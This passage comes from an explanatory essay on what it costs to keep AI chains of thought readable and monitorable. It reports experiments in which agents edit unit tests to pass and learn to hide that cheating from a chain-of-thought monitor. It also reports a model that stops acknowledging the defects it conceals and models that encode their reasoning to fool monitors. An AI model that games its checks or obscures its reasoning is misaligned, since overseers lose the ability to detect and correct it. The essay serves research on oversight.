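Sivakumaran and colleagues report that the full method raises accuracy over the untrained models by 1.8 points for Qwen and 1.5 for Phi. Compared with training for correct answers only, which is the baseline for a capability cost, the full method scores 1.0 points lower for Qwen and 1.6 lower for Phi, and the listener reward alone scores 5.9 and 5.3 points lower.

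For Qwen, the full method gains 3 points of legibility for a loss of 1 point of accuracy. The listener reward alone loses about five times as much accuracy for each point of legibility gained. Combining accuracy and legibility in one reward does worse than the full method on both, so much of the apparent conflict between them comes from how the researchers combined them.

The 1.0- and 1.6-point losses could still be due to chance, because three of the four tests have 250 questions or fewer. On the fourth, a set of 3,259 logic puzzles, the full method lowered Qwen's score by 2.6 points and Phi's by 1.7. The method also used more computation than training for correct answers alone, because the listeners wrote nine continuations for every trace. An equal-compute comparison would probably show larger losses.

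Tandem training applies similar pressure without a separate reward for readability. A "senior" model in training and a frozen "junior" model write each solution together, with one of them chosen at random to write each word. If the senior writes something the junior can't continue, the final answer is more likely to be wrong. The reward depends only on that answer, whereas the listener method computes a reward from the chain of thought.

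West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, first tried this on language models with versions of Llama-2. The senior model used a special bracket notation for arithmetic in 99% of its solutions, and the junior did not know the notation. It disappeared within 20 training updates, which shows that private notation can be easy to remove. The senior's accuracy started at 39% and stayed above the junior's 24%, so it could have fallen by almost 15 percentage points.

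Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, ran the missing comparison with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on competition mathematics. Their junior was a copy of the model from before training. In the table, a problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is right. The last column measures how unpredictable the senior's reasoning is to the junior, in nats per token.

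| Training | Solved alone | Solved with junior | Junior's surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, 200 steps | 55.6% | 52.4% | 0.129 |
| Ordinary GRPO, 120 steps | 53.1% | 50.6% | 0.114 |
| GRPO with weak divergence penalty | 55.2% | 52.1% | 0.131 |
| GRPO with strong divergence penalty | 50.2% | 49.2% | 0.114 |
| Tandem training, 120 steps | 54.9% | 54.7% | 0.118 |

Tandem training lowered the senior's solo score by 0.7 points, well within the standard error of about 2 points on each score. A strong penalty for moving away from the junior lowered it by 5.4 points. Jiao and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages any departure from the junior's style, whereas tandem training discourages only departures that make the pair fail.

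The benefit was clearest when the two models alternated reasoning steps, because together they performed almost as well as the senior model alone. The improvement in predictability is less impressive, because stopping ordinary GRPO at 120 steps made the text slightly more predictable than tandem training did, though it lost 2.4 points. Ordinary GRPO also led the model to use more headings and bold labels, while tandem training led it to use more phrases that connect one step to the next. Neither style is the kind of gibberish that worries people about o3, and a small model trained for 200 steps may never have developed any.

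Each tandem step took about twice as long as an ordinary GRPO step because both models had to run, but training to the selected checkpoint took about a fifth longer (9.4 hours against 7.8). Jiao and colleagues did not ask people to read the resulting text, which may be hard for a person to follow even if an earlier copy of the same model can predict it.

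## The cost of leaving the reasoning unoptimized

A developer can also choose not to base any reward on the chain of thought. The capability cost of this constraint is the capability that such a reward would have added.

### What a developer gives up

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why developers might want to train on the reasoning, one of which is to discourage cheating. While OpenAI was training its then most advanced model, the model learned two ways to avoid unit tests, the automatic checks on its code. GPT-4o caught 95% of these cases when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. Developers may be tempted to add the detector to the reward because it works so well when it can read the reasoning.

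Developers may also want to train the reasoning because shorter reasoning is cheaper and faster, or because they want text they can show to users. A model that refuses to help make a dangerous chemical may first write down information about it in its reasoning that users shouldn't see. Training could remove such passages, but it might also teach the model to hide harmful intentions.

Developers can get presentable text without optimizing the reasoning by having a separate model summarize it for users. Baker and colleagues see no equally simple way to get better performance or cheaper inference. They conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax" by deploying slightly weaker models or spending more on inference.

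OpenAI has adopted a qualified form of the constraint. In April 2026, Guan and colleagues wrote that the company aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" applied directly to chains of thought, which still allows weak pressure and pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly. OpenAI expects unoptimized reasoning to be informative because training a model's answers to be helpful and harmless shapes what it tells users but doesn't penalize what it writes in private, and because training favors whatever private text helps it reach a good answer.

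### Indirect pressure

A reward computed from the reasoning text puts direct pressure on that text, but training can also change it as a side effect. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write inoffensive answers may start to write inoffensive reasoning too. If users see a summary of the reasoning before choosing between two responses, their choices favor reasoning that summarizes well.

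Even fixing loopholes in training tasks could slowly favor cheats that don't show in the reasoning. OpenAI used its monitor to find loopholes and then closed them, but any cheat the monitor missed kept earning rewards. Baker and colleagues found no evidence of this effect, but they thought it needed study.

Supervised training can do the same before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek's filtered and translated examples taught R1 what reasoning should look like without any reward on the text. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a more worrying case from an experiment by Haskins and colleagues. A customer-support model learned from invented company documents to conceal product defects. Further documents described a monitor that read the model's reasoning and threatened a shutdown if it found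 signs of concealment. None of them gave an example of disguised reasoning, and the training used no rewards, yet the model stopped acknowledging the defects in its chain of thought.

A length penalty is a borderline case. It depends only on the number of tokens in the chain of thought, so it doesn't penalize any particular content, but it can still push reasoning out of the text and into the model's internal computation.

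### What a reward on the reasoning did for OpenAI's agents

To test direct pressure on the chain of thought, Baker and colleagues trained a model less advanced than OpenAI's best to repair small codebases until all the tests passed. They told it not to edit the tests but didn't prevent it from doing so. A program counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed once the original tests were restored. One agent earned its reward whenever the tests passed, while a second earned it only if GPT-4o also found no sign of cheating in its chain of thought.

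The second agent solved more tasks honestly throughout training and cheated less overall. With limited training, adding the monitor's reward was a strict improvement, and a developer who leaves the reasoning alone forgoes that gain. With more training, the agent kept cheating but learned to hide it from the monitor.

Baker and colleagues show the gain only as curves, so its size in percentage points is unknown. It also probably depends on the loophole. The first agent was learning to edit tests instead of repairing code, and a reward that discouraged this gave it more practice at repairing code. The monitor would help less on tasks that are harder to cheat on. Earlier research, which Baker and colleagues review, has produced conflicting results on whether rewarding intermediate steps improves performance more than rewarding results alone.

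A developer could instead use the monitor only after training, discarding any solution it flags and asking for another. Baker and colleagues simulated this with up to 32 attempts per task. Early in training, the agent trained against the monitor still solved more tasks honestly than the agent trained without it, and both cheated at the same low rate. Filtering out bad solutions therefore doesn't fully explain the gain. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating rose quickly among the accepted solutions from the agent trained against the monitor but stayed low among those from the other agent.

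Discarding solutions also requires extra attempts. If the monitor rejects 90% of attempts at random, an accepted solution takes ten attempts on average, and all 32 allowed attempts fail about 3% of the time. Midway through training, the agent that had never faced the monitor cheated so openly that it often used up all 32 attempts without producing an acceptable solution.

A developer with a reliable measure of cheating could train against the monitor, stop before the agent began to hide its cheating, and keep the gain in capability. Baker and colleagues had such a measure because they designed their tasks around one easily detected cheat. On real tasks, a developer usually has no such measure, and so can't tell whether fewer alarms mean less cheating or better hiding. Leaving the reasoning unoptimized gives up a real gain, but the developer may have no safe way to get it.

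### Readable and unoptimized at the same time

A language-consistency reward puts pressure on the reasoning, so a developer can't fully enforce readability while leaving the reasoning unoptimized. The methods described earlier that avoid such a reward (readable starting examples, limits on improbable tokens and tandem training) make clear text more likely but don't guarantee it. If the text becomes unreadable anyway, the developer has to accept that or start rewarding readability.

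Some readability rewards are riskier than others. Unlike a program that counts French words, a model that grades clarity bases its score on the content, so it might give a neat cover story a higher score than a muddled but honest account of a cheat. Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer might apply this kind of supervision to only part of the chain of thought and leave the rest unsupervised.

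### Predicting which rewards do harm

Researchers at Google DeepMind devised the framework behind the earlier example of capital letters. It sorts rewards on the text by how they relate to the reward on the outcome.

| Relationship between the rewards | Example of a reward on the text | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| They agree | Higher scores for sound reasoning steps | Improves |
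| They are unrelated | Higher scores for capital letters | None |
| They conflict | A penalty for mentioning a cheat that pays off | Falls |

The researchers tested the framework on two tasks. In one, a model kept track of a series of coin flips, and a monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model put a backdoor into a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other two kinds. Models also found conflicting rewards much harder to learn, which may explain why models in some earlier experiments didn't hide their reasoning when training put pressure on it.

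The prediction that agreeing rewards improve monitorability is less well supported, because monitorability was already high at the start. The framework also assumes that the model's reasoning is transparent before training and that the task requires written reasoning. It makes no prediction about models that can do the task without writing out their reasoning.

The framework concerns monitoring, but it also suggests that leaving the reasoning unoptimized is most wasteful when a reward on the text agrees with the reward on the outcome. Forgoing the text reward may then lower accuracy without making the reasoning any easier to monitor. A length penalty can be unrelated to the outcome reward or conflict with it. In the coin task it conflicted, because it forced the model to use abbreviations that a reader couldn't interpret with certainty.

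Classifying a reward before training is difficult. A penalty for reasoning about cheating conflicts with the outcome reward only if cheating increases that reward. It did in OpenAI's experiment, because the agent could edit the tests. If the developer had closed every loophole, the same penalty would have been harmless but also largely unnecessary. To classify the penalty, the developer has to know which loopholes exist, and finding them is one of the main uses of the monitor.

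### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose using pressure on the reasoning to keep it informative. Their reward is based on mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. For each question $x$, the model writes 16 chains of thought $z_k$, each followed by an output. The reward for output $o_i$ depends on how much more likely it is after its own chain of thought than after a typical one from the group:

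$$\hat{I}_i = \log p(o_i \mid z_i, x) - \log \frac{1}{16} \sum_{k=1}^{16} p(o_i \mid z_k, x)$$

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2 after each of the other 15. The average is about 0.24, so the estimate is log(0.8/0.24), or about 1.2. If the model would give the same output whatever it had written, the estimate is zero, so reasoning that looks genuine but has nothing to do with the output scores zero. Honest reasoning on an easy question also scores zero if all 16 attempts reach the same answer with equal confidence.

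The reward requires no labels for good or bad behavior, but it depends on the chain of thought, so it breaks the rule of leaving the reasoning unoptimized. Anwar and colleagues argue that even following this rule isn't enough. On two of their tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply when training rewarded only the output. In one task, a faulty checker accepted any negative number as the answer to a mathematics problem, and the models learned to write ordinary mathematical reasoning and then give a negative answer.

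That is weaker evidence of hiding than it seems. The task instructions already stated that negative answers would earn more, so the model didn't need to work out the trick in writing. A more complicated cheat might have left more traces in the reasoning.

The other task was to translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean. The checker tested only whether the result compiled, so an empty statement could pass. A separate model judged whether the translation was faithful. The table shows results for Google's Gemma-4-12B, averaged over three runs, near the start and at the end of training.

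| Rewards used in training | Faithful translations | Cheating | Monitor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | 16.5% → 10.4% | 5.6% → 83.2% | 73.5% → 17.1% |
| Compiling and passing the monitor | 16.5% → 0.6% | 5.6% → 97.6% | 68.0% → 1.9% |
| Both, plus mutual information | 10.1% → 15.2% | 4.8% → 18.4% | 65.2% → 51.4% |

By the end, the model with the mutual-information reward had a share of faithful translations 4.8 points higher than the model rewarded only for compiling. But it gained by cheating less on a task with a faulty checker. The new reward's capability cost should be measured against a model trained with a correct checker. Anwar and colleagues made that comparison with two small Qwen models, one on programming and one on mathematics. Adding the mutual-information reward could lower the share of correct answers, but careful tuning mostly removed the loss. They show this as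 curves, and choosing settings after seeing the results tends to make a cost look smaller. A version of Llama-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 seemed to lose more on the mathematics task.

A larger test gave inconsistent results. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B for 500 steps on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With an ordinary prompt, the model trained on mutual information scored 81.6%, and one trained on correct answers scored 91.4%. When the prompt explained the mutual-information reward and how to exploit it, they scored 90.0% and 89.8% respectively. The 9.8-point gap may reflect the missing reward for correct answers, since the table of results lists mutual information as the first model's only objective, but that wouldn't explain why the gap vanished when the prompt changed.

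The same test checked for an obvious exploit of the reward: copying the answer into the reasoning. With a prompt stating that the grader favored reasoning that made the answer predictable, the share of chains of thought containing at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. The mutual-information estimate rose by about a quarter. Anwar and colleagues don't consider the difference meaningful, and a judge found deliberate exploitation in only about 1% of cases. But the copying suggests that a model that knew about the reward could raise its score without reasoning more openly.

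The reward also can't rule out a private code, because it uses the model's own predictions to measure what the text reveals. The researchers tested this by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for solving simple equations while convincing a monitor that it would fail. The model left steps out of its reasoning, and its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60%. They then added the mutual-information reward in five runs. One model stopped trying to fool the monitor and solved nearly everything, and three partly succeeded at both solving the equations and fooling the monitor. The fifth wrote heavily encoded text that earned the highest mutual-information score, but it failed the task. For small models, at least, hiding reasoning can reduce accuracy more than showing it does.

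Readability scores would have missed most of these changes. A judge using the rubric from Emmons and colleagues gave the original Lean model 4.0 out of 4 for legibility after training on compiling alone, but only 0.98 for coverage, so a readability reward would have had nothing left to improve. Coverage can also mislead. On the mathematics task, adding the reward for passing the monitor raised coverage from 2.1 to 3.3 while the monitor's accuracy fell further, as the model wrote more complete reasoning for answers it didn't give.

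### Monitorability without a reward on the text

Ordinary training can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues call this a "free gift" because it appears when training rewards only correct answers and format. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on different kinds of data. The table shows the average change in g-mean², OpenAI's measure of monitorability. The instruction-following data are requests with checkable requirements, such as a word limit.

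| Training data | Largest gain in first 300 steps | Further change by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The middle column takes the best result from several checkpoints, so noise alone would make it positive. The gain from science data may not be real, but the differences between kinds of data are probably too large to be only noise.

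Average task performance rose in most runs, regardless of how monitorability changed. The main exception was training on instruction-following data alone, which made the 1.5-billion-parameter model highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks. A developer who chose data purely for monitorability could therefore make the model less capable, even without rewarding the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues show the loss in performance only as a curve.

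Training on instruction-following data in a second stage looks more promising. After 600 steps on the other subjects and 600 on instruction following, peak g-mean² was 0.64 for Qwen and 0.57 for the smaller model. Without the second stage, the peaks were 0.54 and 0.42. But the two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps and the others for 800, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training.

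The smaller model's g-mean² was also lower after training on harder mathematics problems: 0.39 for easy problems, 0.36 for a mixture and 0.21 for hard ones. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model solved too few hard problems to develop consistent ways of reasoning. Average task scores ranged from 33.0% to 41.4% across these three models and two others trained with higher length limits.

Part of the gain may come from the way researchers measure it. The models that gained most attended more to the prompt and often attended less to their reasoning when answering. Most of the tests plant a hint in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt may be more likely to mention the hint, even if its reasoning doesn't produce the answer. As a check, Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusion of a chain of thought and tested whether the answer changed to match. This measure agreed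 well with g-mean² for Qwen but less consistently for the smaller model.

### What shorter reasoning saves

Length penalties produce the largest measured saving of any pressure on the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA with a penalty that favored short reasoning only when the answer was correct. They then tried to restore the lost detail with the mutual-information reward and a penalty for changing the model's outputs. The table shows results on 198 questions, with the judge's scores converted to percentages.

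| Model | Accuracy | Average reasoning tokens | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 1,221 | 97% | 89% |
| After length penalty | 46% | 316 | 96% | 74% |
| Partly restored | 47% | 448 | 96% | 81% |
| Mostly restored | 46% | 886 | 98% | 86% |

The length penalty removed 74% of the tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy. Without the penalty, a developer would pay for 3.9 times as many tokens to get about the same score. The shortened reasoning was as easy to read as before, but it left out more of the steps behind the answer. Restoring the first 7 points of coverage of those steps took 132 extra tokens per answer, or about 19 per point. The next 5 points took 438, or about 88 per point.

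Each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 4 points, so the penalty could have lowered accuracy by several points without the test showing it. The test set, GPQA Diamond, is also a subset of the main GPQA set used for training. Unless the researchers removed the overlap, the compressed model could have memorized some of the answers, which would hide a loss of accuracy.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found in their test of flattery that missing reasoning steps don't always make a monitor less effective. But Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor.

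Xiong and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they varied the maximum length allowed during training. The smaller model's average g-mean² was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limits slightly improved its performance. A limit only stops attempts that run too long, which may discourage rambling, while a penalty keeps rewarding the model for removing steps even when its reasoning is already short. A developer may therefore be able to cut some waste without losing much that a monitor needs, but a strong length penalty is likely to remove useful steps too.

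## Paying in computation, and the rise of unwritten reasoning

A length penalty saves money by shortening the chain of thought. A developer can also pay for more written reasoning by running a smaller model for longer. This trade underlies OpenAI's "monitorability tax", which Guan and colleagues found in their experiments.

### A smaller model that reasons for longer

The researchers measured monitorability with 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. Some use planted hints, like the tests described earlier. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions, which experts list in advance, and the monitor has to identify the one the model used. In the rest, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the output, such as whether a program cheats its tests. An average over such different tests can hide low monitorability on some of them. OpenAI found its models very monitorable in general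 but barely monitorable on Scruples, a test of flattery.

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of 100, then gave each one reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and programming tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared the monitorability scores (g-mean²) of models with the same average pass rate on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and programming-contest problems from Codeforces. A smaller model at higher effort could match the pass rate of a large model at low effort, with a higher monitorability score. OpenAI's explanation is that a larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything.

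OpenAI marks the extra computation on a chart but does not discuss its size in the text. The calculation itself is simple. If $c$ is a model's computation per token and $t$ the number of tokens it writes, the cost of using the small model $S$ instead of the large model $L$ is roughly

$$\text{cost factor} = \frac{c_S \, t_S}{c_L \, t_L}$$

Suppose the small model needs a quarter of the computation per token but has to write 12,000 tokens to match what the large model does in 2,000. It then uses 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, times as much computation as the large model. The developer could have used the same computation to let the large model write 3,000 tokens. If each doubling of inference computation adds 3 points, that would have raised the large model's score by about 1.8 points.

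| Option | Tokens per answer | Computation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 2,000 | 1.0 | 60.0% |
| Small model, long reasoning | 12,000 | 1.5 | 60.0% |
| Large model, slightly longer reasoning | 3,000 | 1.5 | 61.8% |

Choosing the small model therefore takes 50% more computation than the top row and gives 1.8 points lower accuracy than the bottom row. Both differences are forms of the monitorability tax, and the compute-equivalent formula converts one into the other.

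OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna needs 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of an article by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka. If the two models used the same computation per token, Luna would use 1.8 times as much computation in total. If Luna used half as much per token, its total would be 0.9 times Sol's. The totals would be equal if Luna used about 56% as much computation per token as Sol. OpenAI does not publish the models' sizes, so the comparison gives only a possible range for the difference in computation. It also doesn't cover how easy each model is to monitor, so it can't show whether a developer would gain any legibility from the extra tokens.

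### A different item on the same menu

This extra computation is not comparable with the accuracy gaps in earlier sections, which come from changing how a model learns. In OpenAI's comparison, all the models had the same kind of training, with no rule imposed on any of them, and the developer only chooses which one to run and for how long. The extra computation needed when switching to a smaller model is therefore no evidence of how much a readability reward would reduce accuracy.

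The developer can also make this choice separately for each request, whereas a constraint in training applies to every answer the model gives. If a small model costs 1.5 times as much to run, and the developer uses it only for the tenth of its traffic where misbehaviour would do the most harm, the total bill rises by about 5%.

The cost factor leaves out delay, as OpenAI acknowledges. A model writes its tokens one after another, so in the example above the customer would wait three times as long even if the small model wrote twice as fast. It also leaves out training. A developer that has only a large model must first train a small one, although this should cost much less than training the large one did.

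The most serious omission is tasks that no small model can do. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never stored, and if the large model solves problems that the small one fails however long it reasons, no amount of inference closes the gap. Two models with equal pass rates may also fail on different questions. OpenAI tested capability on mathematics, science and programming, the subjects it had used in training, and warns that the trade-off may change elsewhere. It also trained each model only once, so the medium-sized model may have been noticeably off the trend by chance.

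Extra computation can also make models easier to monitor in other ways. Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor oversees a strong model better when the monitor reasons for longer, and that it improves faster when it can read the strong model's chain of thought. OpenAI also asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had made meaningful use of the hint. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. The model's reasoning about the follow-up question was more useful to the monitor than its reply alone, which suggests that models disclose less to users than they do in their private reasoning.

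Follow-up questions could require the least computation of these options, because a developer can save them for suspicious cases. If an answer takes 2,000 tokens and a follow-up takes 1,000, following up on every answer adds 50% to the tokens the model writes, while following up on one in twenty adds 2.5%. OpenAI calls its results with follow-up questions preliminary because it tried only a few kinds.

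### How much a model can do without writing

All these methods depend on the model needing to write in order to think, and that need is shrinking. No-CoT capability is what a model can do when it answers without written reasoning. As it rises, models can do more reasoning that is hard to see.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) examines how each stage of development affects a model's ability to reason without writing a chain of thought (no-CoT capability) and its ability to change what its chain of thought shows (controllability). Base models that predicted text better, as measured by lower perplexity, had higher no-CoT capability, as did models with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. The researchers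 conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

The conclusion partly revises one OpenAI reported in December 2025, that monitorability rose early in two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and then changed little. Those runs covered only the reinforcement learning stage, whereas the later study finds the growth in silent reasoning mainly in pretraining and architecture.

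Log-perplexity is the average, over the $N$ tokens of a test text, of how surprised the model was by each token:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The model's typical probability for the correct next token is then $e^{-\ell}$. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure of progress, gives approximate values on the company's own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds a figure that Microsoft published for its MAI-2 base model, measured on the same text with the same tokenization. The last column assumes natural logarithms.

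| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the next token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft MAI-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small steps in log-perplexity make a large difference over a whole passage because the probabilities of its tokens multiply. A model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token passage about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

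Better prediction probably improves silent reasoning because people don't write down most of their reasoning. A programmer's next line may depend on a calculation that appears nowhere in the file, and a model can predict that line only by doing the calculation internally. Pretraining rewards every improvement in this skill.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post from December, turns the relationship into a forecast. A no-CoT time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can do without written reasoning. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, the estimate for OpenAI's internal model is 25 minutes, with a range from 15 to 50. If the trend continues, models will do hour-long tasks silently by 2027. The forecast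 needs caution, since the range for the present value spans a factor of 3.3, while growth from 25 minutes to an hour is a factor of only 2.4.

The correlation behind the forecast is strong but hard to interpret. Newer models tend to have lower perplexity and to be better at nearly everything, so silent reasoning could improve alongside prediction without depending on it. draganover also checked 25 open-weight models, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to OpenAI. Barlark reports that the test text for these models was code, documents and Slack messages from one alignment team, so their perplexities aren't on the same scale as OpenAI's.

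It is also hard for outside researchers to measure how well models perform without written reasoning, because some public models don't let users turn reasoning off. The post excluded any Claude model that reasoned in more than 10% of samples, and for the other models it marked any sample with reasoning as wrong. A model that reasoned in 10% of samples, and would have solved half of those without written reasoning, would lose 5 percentage points. The method therefore tends to understate what these models can do without writing out their reasoning.

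High no-CoT capability also doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, since a model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. Pachocki and colleagues call both of their measures imperfect proxies. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that, in some of their tests, models with more control over their chains of thought were no better at evading a monitor. But Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, reports that in one evaluation, telling the model that someone was monitoring its chain of thought made it write a shorter one.

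### Layers that run more than once

Changing a model's architecture can directly increase unwritten reasoning. A standard Transformer passes each token once through a stack of layers. Later tokens can use the internal results stored for earlier ones, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced. A chain of unwritten calculation therefore can't be longer than the stack, which is why the model has to write out some of its reasoning on hard tasks.

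Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains the effect on safety with the example of a scheme that takes a model 1,000 layers' worth of processing. A model with 100 layers needs ten passes, so it has to write down at least nine intermediate results, any of which a monitor might catch. A model with 200 layers has to write down at least four, and one with 1,000 could finish without writing any.

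Looped Transformers add depth by running the same layers again. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as an example. Each token goes through the model's 22 layers twice, which gives it the depth of 44 layers with the weights of 22. This saves memory for the weights, but each token still takes about as much computation as it would in a model with 44 separate layers, and the stored results for earlier tokens take as much space. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing that storage between the two passes, which halved the space needed but made the model worse.

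Shortly before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had used such a technique, which it called recurrent depth, and that the model would reveal less of its thinking as a result. OpenAI has not confirmed this. According to Infobae, Pachocki called the report confused but did not deny that Astra had greater depth. He said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra is probably looped but points out that extra ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well.

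Which of the two OpenAI chose matters little for monitoring, because doubling the depth roughly halves the number of intermediate results a model must write out in a long calculation, whether the layers are new or reused. However, looping makes further increases in depth easier, because a developer can add passes without adding weights. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, which summarizes coverage by TechCrunch, describes Astra's use of the technique as limited so far. It quotes a warning from Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, that OpenAI could increase the repetition until the chain of thought was no longer useful for monitoring.

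A looped model is an alternative baseline for estimating the capability lost to legibility constraints, so it matters how much looping adds when computation is equal. The evidence on this is mixed. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* reports that a German team tested a 12-layer model that could repeat each layer up to three times. It did 6.4% better on mathematics than a conventional 36-layer model using the same amount of computation. Looping barely helped with everyday knowledge, which a model has to store in its weights. These models had about 200 million parameters, far fewer than any commercial system.

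Scale may change the result. In another comparison that Raschka describes, a conventional Transformer beat models with repeated layers at the smallest size, but a repeated-layer model that varied the number of repeats by token caught up with it and often beat it at larger sizes. Several of the designs performed almost equally with the largest training budget. Anthropic's Fable model, asked by Astral Codex Ten, estimated that doubling depth by looping gains 0.03 of a model generation, against 0.25 for doubling it with new layers. This doesn't contradict the German result, because the estimate is a model's guess and new layers also add weights.

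The Chinese developer Z.ai has already built a large model this way. kv.by's *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4* reports that GLM-5.4 runs a block of 28 layers twice. In a trial with a 30-billion-parameter model, looping raised training costs by about 10% and noticeably improved performance, mostly in mathematics, scientific reasoning and long documents. Z.ai added the loops to an existing model because looped models trained from scratch had done worse than ordinary ones at equal computation. Nanbeige's developers, however, found that starting from scratch worked better. Developers have not yet settled on a method, and estimates of what looping adds may rise as they do.

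It is also unclear how much looping contributed to Astra's lower monitorability. According to the Chinese translation in 华尔街见闻, Raschka doubts that looping explains the shorter chains of thought, because a better model makes fewer mistakes, backtracks less and needs fewer written steps. Those improvements would account for shorter text, but a result Barlark describes is harder to explain this way. When draganover fitted the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT ability using only earlier models, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra was about 8 above it on another. OpenAI had included Astra in its own fit, which pulled the line towards Astra and made its result look normal.

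A deviation that large is unlikely to be noise, although a line fitted to a few models can understate the normal scatter. Something other than better prediction seems to have raised Astra's silent ability. Looping is an obvious candidate, but Astra's post-training also differed from that of earlier models.

### When the baseline moves

The ablations in earlier sections compare models with the same architecture, so they can measure only the cost of tidy wording. A developer that wants important reasoning to stay in writing may also have to give up designs that need less of it. If $A_{\text{any}}$ is the accuracy of the best available model, $A_{\text{written}}$ that of the best model that still relies on written reasoning, and $A_{\text{plain}}$ that of the same kind of model when its wording must be readable, the total cost is

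$$A_{\text{any}} - A_{\text{plain}} = (A_{\text{any}} - A_{\text{written}}) + (A_{\text{written}} - A_{\text{plain}})$$

Suppose a new architecture arrives between two generations of models that are trained with equal computation.

| Model | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Best available design | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| Relies on written reasoning, any wording | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| Relies on written reasoning, plain wording | 59.5% | 62.5% |

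Tidy wording lowers performance by half a point in both generations, so an ablation of a readability reward would give the same reassuring result each time. But the total loss rises from 0.5 to 5.5 points. At 3 points per doubling of computation, making up the loss would take about 3.6 times the computation, up from 1.12 times. That exceeds the roughly threefold penalty at which written reasoning would lose out, according to the LessWrong guess mentioned at the start. The numbers are invented, since no developer has published this comparison, but they show how the total loss can grow while the ablation result stays the same.

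A developer could keep the better model and require it to write out its reasoning. If the model can answer correctly in 50 tokens, requiring 1,000 tokens of reasoning first multiplies the output by 21 without improving accuracy. The text may also be of little use to a monitor, because it may only justify an answer the model had already reached.

Running a smaller model for longer will probably become less worthwhile for the same reason. As prediction improves, small models will also be able to do more without writing out their reasoning, so a developer who wants a model that still needs its chain of thought will have to use an even smaller one and pay for more tokens.

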